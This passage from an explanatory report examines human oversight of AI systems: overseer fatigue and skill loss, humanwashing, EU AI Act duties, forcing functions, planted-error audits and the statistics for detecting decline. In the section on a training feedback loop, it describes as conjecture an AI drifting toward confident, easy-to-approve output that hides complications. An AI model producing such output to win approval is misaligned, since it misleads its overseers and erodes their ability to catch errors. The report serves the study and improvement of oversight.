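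Green's argument applies from the first day of use. *The oversight paradox* (July 2026), an opinion article published by the World Economic Forum, adds that oversight is likely to get worse over time, because as AI improves, it takes over more of the work that keeps overseers in practice. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them, and who may gradually become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out.

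This is largely Bainbridge's argument about process operators, applied to the law. The article concludes that a regulation can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but not that they can still tell when they should. It recommends that the rules require overseers to show that they can override the system.

The article's evidence is mostly about how fast AI has improved. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, human experts get about 65% right, while the best AI score rose from 39% in late 2023 to about 94% in 2026. AI has overtaken the experts on such questions, but the scores don't measure whether the experts have become worse at them. Direct evidence of lost skill is more limited, and the Polish and Norwegian studies of colonoscopy conflict. The article offers no data for its claim that in many cases today's overseers could no longer do the job without AI.

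### Humanwashing

An organisation may also gain from having a reviewer who changes nothing. People can use phrases like "human in the loop" to present a system in the best possible light, which Wilson and colleagues call *humanwashing*, by analogy with greenwashing. The benefits office could truthfully state in a leaflet that a human makes every decision, even if the official spends four seconds on each claim.

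Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has on the decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. If the person has no evident effect, the claim is probably humanwashing. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how common the practice is, though they plan to study how often people in such roles override the AI.

They also argue that the law has encouraged it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions about people based *solely* on automated processing, so adding a human reviewer can take a system outside that rule. Regulators have tried to prevent this, and the World Economic Forum article notes that they do not accept a token review. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh the relevant data.

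The AI Act offers less of an incentive to involve a person just to avoid the rules. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, make clear that human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk. The benefits office would have to provide effective oversight because its system is high-risk, and it could not avoid the rules by pointing to its official.

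### What the duty can still achieve

Even if many overseers perform poorly, the duty has some value because it assigns responsibility to organisations that might otherwise leave it with the person who clicks "approve". If the benefits office doubled the official's caseload to 80 claims a day, a claimant's lawyer could argue that the office had failed to give the "necessary support". Green's worry that the official will take the blame therefore carries less weight under Article 26, provided the authorities enforce it.

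The duty also forces design choices. A provider will not be able to sell a high-risk system whose output nobody can override, or whose scores an official cannot interpret. Such choices can affect how well people check a system's output, as the drawn routes did in the largest mazes of Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments.

Technical standards could make the duty more precise. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association, describes the planned European standard as a way to turn the legal duties into engineering and management measures. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has also issued a guideline on Article 14. ISO/IEC 42105, an international standard with guidance on human oversight, was open for comments until February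 2026.

The draft European standard comes closest to requiring evidence of how overseers perform. The German standards body DIN published it in August 2026 as part of *AI trustworthiness framework*, and the public consultation ran until 7 October. It includes clauses on overloaded overseers, reviewing who is assigned to oversight, and testing for automation bias. The clause on testing is less than a page long, so it can hardly describe an experiment in detail.

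The usefulness of such a test will depend largely on who takes it and when. A provider that tests a group of volunteers once, before selling the system, learns roughly how a new official will behave in the first week. To find out whether oversight has declined, somebody would have to test the benefits office's own officials and retest them after they had worked with the ranking for a year.

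## Proposals for keeping overseers attentive and skilled

Retesting could show a benefits office that its officials had become worse at catching errors, but it would not make them better. Mitchell and colleagues propose more than twenty measures that might help. Their position paper does not report an experiment, so the evidence for each measure has to come from elsewhere.

### Does oversight wear people down?

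Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" in two stages. First, users who have to judge an agent's actions and follow its plan while pursuing their own goal cope by taking shortcuts. In a study they cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The shortcuts then give people fewer chances to look for evidence, consider alternatives and practise the task, so they eventually lose the skill they need to check the agent's work properly.

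The evidence is better for the first stage than for the second. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for lasting loss of ability on the Polish colonoscopy study, the brain recordings of essay writers, and complaints on blogs and Reddit from people who found supervising AI tedious. Most of this evidence concerns people who handed work over to AI rather than people who checked its work. A lawyer who compares every clause of an AI-drafted contract with the client's instructions is still practising much of a lawyer's craft. The loss probably comes from delegating a task and approving the result unread, so the slogan is too broad.

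Some people expect the problem to pass as users adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent prompts the user to authorise steps in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for habits to catch up. Neither side has long-term data, but the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment caught more defects after seeing which ones they had missed. People may well adapt if they learn about their mistakes, but they seldom get that feedback in ordinary work with AI.

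### A feedback loop through training

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a way in which weak oversight could change the AI itself. The loop has four steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

1. *A tired overseer approves more readily.* Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, and reviewers on GitHub approved more AI-written code as they gained experience. Both findings have other possible explanations.
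2. *The developer counts the approval as a success.* Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they judge agents partly by how often users object. Mitchell and colleagues don't document a case in which careless approvals of an agent's actions went into its training.
3. *Training then favours output that is easy to approve*, such as confident summaries and plans that leave out complications. This is conjecture. It rests on research in which people preferred and trusted chatbots that agreed with them, which shows what users' ratings might reward but not that any agent has changed in this way.
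4. *The easier output weakens the overseer's judgement further.* People do mistake a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, for a sign of accuracy. Whether such output does lasting damage to their judgement is unknown.

Mitchell and colleagues fairly call the loop "potential". Training on approvals would be enough to create it, without anyone intending to, if reviewers were approving work they had not checked carefully. A developer could test for it by training one version of an agent on all approvals and another only on approvals that an independent auditor had confirmed, then comparing how many errors reviewers catch in each version's work. Developers increasingly use AI systems instead of people to rate output. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a further loss of human correction, but it could also weaken the loop, since the training data would include fewer approvals from tired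 reviewers.

They use the loop to answer another objection, that alignment (training AI systems to do what people intend) will make oversight unnecessary. They argue that if tired people rate the AI's outputs, training will reproduce the raters' blind spots. This answer is only as strong as the case for the loop. They also argue that some failures will remain because users want conflicting things from the same system. A simpler reply is that better alignment would justify less checking by making errors rarer, but somebody would first have to measure how rare they had become. Users' satisfaction is a poor measure of that.

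### What each measure would change

The proposed measures target different terms in the checking rule, p × d × L > c, where p is the expected chance of an error, d is the chance that a check finds it, L is the user's loss if it goes undetected, and c is the effort of checking.

| Measure | Example | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Friction before approval | Reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's | Raises d, and lowers the extra c of a full check because some thinking is compulsory |
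| Fewer, better-chosen decisions | The agent asks only about risky actions | Lowers the total c, and raises p and L for the decisions that remain |
| Planted errors | A manager hides known errors in the AI's output | Raises p, and measures d |
| Review-time records | An alert appears when reviews get shorter but approvals stay as frequent | Raises L if somebody acts on the records |
| Unaided practice | Staff regularly do the task without AI | Raises d and lowers c over months |
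| Breaks and rotation | Reviewers change tasks during the day | Raises d and lowers c within the day |
| Separated roles | The person who approves gains nothing from approving | Raises L, and lowers the cost of objecting |

### Friction before approval

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes users think before they see or accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such features online in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and analysed the answers of 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

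Some participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and some of these also saw a warning when the AI was unsure. Others had to click for the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. These three forcing functions worked about equally well.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
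| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

(People without AI answered the same questions but saw no suggestion.)

When the AI was wrong, the forcing functions recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost because of its suggestions. But they did not change overall accuracy, so participants must have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases they picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time instead of 72%. Forcing functions are therefore most useful where accepting a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one.

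The experiment also bears on the objection that better tools and clearer explanations will suffice. Participants had an explanation for every suggestion, but without a forcing function they almost never found the right ingredient when the AI had missed it. Explanations can help when they make an error easy to see, as the routes drawn on large mazes did. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools help, but point out that no interface eliminates the fatigue of a long session.

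Users dislike forcing functions, but only mildly. Participants rated systems with them as more complex than systems without them (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They were also slightly less willing to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), though chance could explain that difference. A greater concern for designers is that the people who liked and trusted a system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. A company that chooses the version its users prefer may therefore choose the one that lets the most errors through.

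Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, found a similar mismatch. They had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Some first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental load, but users thought the "what if" question was more helpful. Asking both questions didn't help further and may have done harm.

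Buçinca and colleagues' participants spent about 15 minutes on the task, so their results can't show whether the effect of friction fades over time. A reviewer asked the same question fifty times a day may learn to answer it without thinking, as Bainbridge's operators copied numbers into their logs. One way to slow this is to interrupt people only where they lack expertise. In *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, Yang and Ma (2026) had language models add cautions according to a stated profile of the user's expertise. Given the profile of a language-technology expert, the models intervened on 1 of 30 computing questions and on all 30 medical and legal ones. However, they tested the models without human users.

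### Telling people how much they rely on AI

Maier and colleagues tried to change people's use of AI without restricting it. In their fractions experiment, participants did ten exercises and then six more without help. One group never had AI. The other four had an assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Of these four groups, one received feedback on their reliance on the assistant, one was rewarded with points for relying on it less, one received both, and one received neither.

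The feedback after each exercise described how the learner had just used the assistant and explained what that meant for their practice. It also suggested something to watch for in their own understanding, but never told them how much help to ask for.

Learners who got the feedback requested the complete answer on about 12% of exercises, compared with 17% for those who didn't (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00). On the final test, learners with feedback solved about 66% of the problems, compared with 60% for those without it, or one extra problem for every three people (odds ratio 1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33). Both effects passed preregistered one-sided tests, but both intervals reach an odds ratio of 1, which means no effect, so the evidence is only promising. The learners with feedback also did no better than those who had never had AI, who solved 65%.

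The feedback seems to have worked by weakening a habit. After asking for one complete answer, learners with feedback asked for the next one 56% of the time, compared with 70% for learners without it. In terms of the checking rule, the feedback draws attention to a loss that users tend to leave out, the future fall in their own d.

A version for overseers might tell a programmer that they had approved each of the last sixty commands in about two seconds. Another experiment would have to test whether that makes the programmer read the next command.

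### Fewer and better-chosen decisions

Another approach is to ask overseers for less attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest listing the actions an agent may take without approval, and letting it finish a logical unit of work before showing all the changes together. *When Should Users Check?* (Weitekamp and MacLellan, 2025) presents a model for choosing when an agent should pause for confirmation. It compares the time a confirmation takes with the time the user would need to find a mistake later, correct it and redo the steps that followed. When 48 people supervised agents, tasks took 13.5% less time with these pauses than with a single confirmation at the end, and 81% of the participants preferred them. The time saved does not show that people caught more errors.

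Automatic checks can also select what a person reviews. In *EverydayBench* (2026), an AI judge caught 428 of 472 planted errors, such as swapped citations and altered figures, and wrongly flagged 14 of 120 unaltered items. If it worked equally well on 1,000 reports, 20 of which contained an error, it would flag about 133 reports, including 18 of the 20 with errors. A reviewer who read only the flagged reports would find an error in about one in seven instead of one in fifty. Under the earlier assumptions about an analyst's time, checking is worthwhile when more than one report in sixteen contains an error, so the judge would make it worthwhile here, though two errors would go unreviewed.

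If automatic checks work this well, perhaps people shouldn't check for errors that a programmer can define exactly. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a program applying fixed rules found all 553 faults that the researchers had planted in recorded research evidence, without flagging any of the unaltered originals, while two AI judges found 62% and 58%. Other errors are harder to define. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the AI reviewers together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the reviewers may also have made many mistaken complaints.

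Better automatic checks can also leave people less able to take over when the checks fail. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that decides how much to spend on keeping its reviewers in practice. While the automatic checker works, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors with a weak checker and 99.3% with a strong one, but with the strong one it no longer pays for routine practice. If the strong checker fails after a long period of normal service, staff at first catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% with the weak checker.

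These results are simulated and depend on the chosen assumptions. The managers in the model cut back on practice deliberately, even though they foresee the loss of skill and bear the full harm of every error. They do so because extra human skill prevents fewer errors while a strong checker is working, too few to justify the practice it requires. Over the long run, the organisation with the strong checker still misses fewer errors (8.8% against 15.0%), even counting the periods when the checker fails. Its choice is a bad one only if errors during those periods are especially serious, or if the law or its customers require a minimum standard at all times.

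### Planting errors to see who finds them

Mitchell and colleagues also propose hiding known errors in an agent's output and treating the ones people miss as direct evidence that their judgement has weakened. Airports have done something similar for years. Their X-ray systems project images of guns, knives and bombs onto pictures of real passengers' bags, then immediately show the security officer whether the threat was a projection.

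*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. It compared the officers' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their baggage. Officers who found more planted images also found more real objects. A score one standard deviation higher on the planted images was associated with almost 50% higher odds of finding a real object. Planted errors can therefore indicate how well people detect real ones. But officers found the planted images more often than the real objects, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that someone would stop 90% of actual threats.

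The officers' scores also rose over the four years. They may have become more skilled or grown familiar with the images, or the airport may have chosen better recruits. They searched for threats themselves, without automated explosive detection, so they were not overseeing AI. Still, their experience suggests that people can watch for rare events for years without steadily getting worse, at least when the system regularly shows them threats and gives them feedback. These officers also changed position about every 20 minutes.

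Planted errors may improve attention as well as measure it, because people are more likely to overlook things they rarely see. At one airport, 2.9% of bags carried a planted image. Missing a planted error does no direct harm, however, so the method will change behaviour only if reviewers care about their score or worry that the next error is real.

The planted errors also have to look natural. *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found visible flaws in about one in six projected images, though they had only a small effect on detection. An office would also face a risk that airports avoid, because an error planted in a report stays there until somebody removes it, whereas a projected gun disappears from the screen.

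### When catches fall from 16 to 9

Suppose a team of five reviews an AI system's reports, and the team's manager plants 20 errors in them each month. The team catches 16 (80%) in January and 9 (45%) in June, which looks alarming.

With only 20 errors in each month, the fall of 35 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 58 points. If the team's real ability hadn't changed, a gap this large in either direction would occur about one time in twenty (p = 0.048 by Fisher's exact test). The team has probably got worse, but the manager can't tell whether the decline is slight or severe. The calculation assumes that the June errors were no harder than the January ones, and that the manager did not pick January because it was unusually good.

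Smaller declines would usually go unnoticed. The manager would need about 140 planted errors in each period, or seven months' worth, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 65%.

Each reviewer saw about four planted errors a month, so the results are almost useless for judging individuals. Buser and colleagues found that an airport needed about 100 images per officer before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend a stricter standard when a poor score has consequences for the officer, which required about 160 to 320 images. At four planted errors a month, a reviewer would take more than two years to reach even 100.

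The manager should also count false alarms. Gan and Gan recommend a standard measure of the ability to tell good work from bad:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct items wrongly flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Suppose the team also reviewed 80 reports a month that the manager knew to be correct. If it wrongly flagged 8 of them in both months, d′ fell from 2.12 to 1.16, which means the team became worse at telling good reports from bad. But if it wrongly flagged 8 in January and only 1 in June, d′ was 2.12 in both months. The reviewers could then distinguish errors as well as before but had become more reluctant to object, which retraining would not help. They may have been reluctant because objections annoy the people who want the reports.

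A sensible manager would immediately take easy precautions, such as adding a second reader for the most consequential reports, and plant 40 more errors of similar difficulty over the next few weeks. The team should find about 32 of them if it still catches 80%, or about 18 if it catches 45%. Random variation would rarely hide a difference that large.

If the decline is confirmed, the manager could return some of the reports whose errors the reviewers missed, tell them that each contains a mistake, and give them plenty of time. Reviewers who now find the errors still have the skill but weren't paying enough attention, so a lighter load, breaks or fewer routine reports may help. Those who still can't find them need practice or training, or were never suited to the job.

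Mitchell and colleagues call such measures a form of workplace surveillance and warn that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. Review time is especially vulnerable because a reviewer can leave a report open without reading it. It is also hard to interpret, since Dissanayake and colleagues found in their interviews that no single behaviour consistently marked good or bad oversight. Results on planted errors are harder to fake. Telling the team about these errors in advance and reporting only group results would make the monitoring less intrusive, and 20 errors a month are too few to give useful individual results anyway.

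### Practice, breaks and rotation

Some regulators already require people to maintain skills that would otherwise fade with automation. Gan and Gan report that American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter. Operators who work fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning, and all operators take an operating test each year. Airline pilots must have completed three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

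Some evidence supports the case for recent practice. Among 126 airline pilots, recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. But encouraging practice does not ensure that it happens. The US aviation regulator urged airlines in 2013 to give pilots more manual flying, and three years later government auditors found that the regulator was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

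An organisation that plans to retrain people once the AI fails has to allow for the time before retraining helps. If reviewers lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes four months to help, they will still have enough skill in the fourth month only if they start with about 1.37 times what they need. The 10% is Gan and Gan's illustration and may not be typical.

For a team that reviews AI-written code, unaided practice might mean fixing some faults by hand every week. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which would combine practice with rotation. They also propose enforced breaks, and shifts for long-running work. They support these ideas mostly with older studies of vigilance and of people supervising uncrewed vehicles. Rotation is harder with agents than in baggage screening, because each bag is a separate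 case, while an agent's task may run for hours. A reviewer who takes over halfway through knows little about the earlier steps, so rotation could relieve boredom but create an out-of-the-loop problem unless the team allows time for a proper handover.

### Separating the overseer from the beneficiary

The last group of measures concerns overseers' motives. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who approves an AI's work should have the expertise to judge it and should not benefit from approving it. They also recommend removing targets that reward volume. A programmer who must finish six tasks by Friday has more reason to approve whatever the agent proposes than a colleague without that deadline.

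The colleague also knows less about the task, so each check takes longer and may find fewer problems. Separation therefore makes most sense for a few consequential actions, such as changes to a payment system. It does not help someone who uses an agent alone at home.

Rewards need to target the specific behaviour they are meant to change. Maier and colleagues' points scheme cut the number of exercises on which learners used the assistant by about a quarter, but it had no clear effect on requests for complete answers, which it was meant to discourage. A bonus for rejecting an AI's output could similarly produce more rejections without better ones. A bonus for finding planted errors, with a deduction for false alarms, would come closer to rewarding accurate rejections.

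Mitchell and colleagues don't expect any single measure to be enough, and recommend combining several that address different parts of the problem. That is reasonable, since a break won't help a reviewer who never learned the job, and one with four seconds per decision can't make use of training. But participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study gained nothing from a second question added to the first, and every added measure leaves less time for checking. A team would do better to add measures one at a time and keep those that help its reviewers catch more planted errors.
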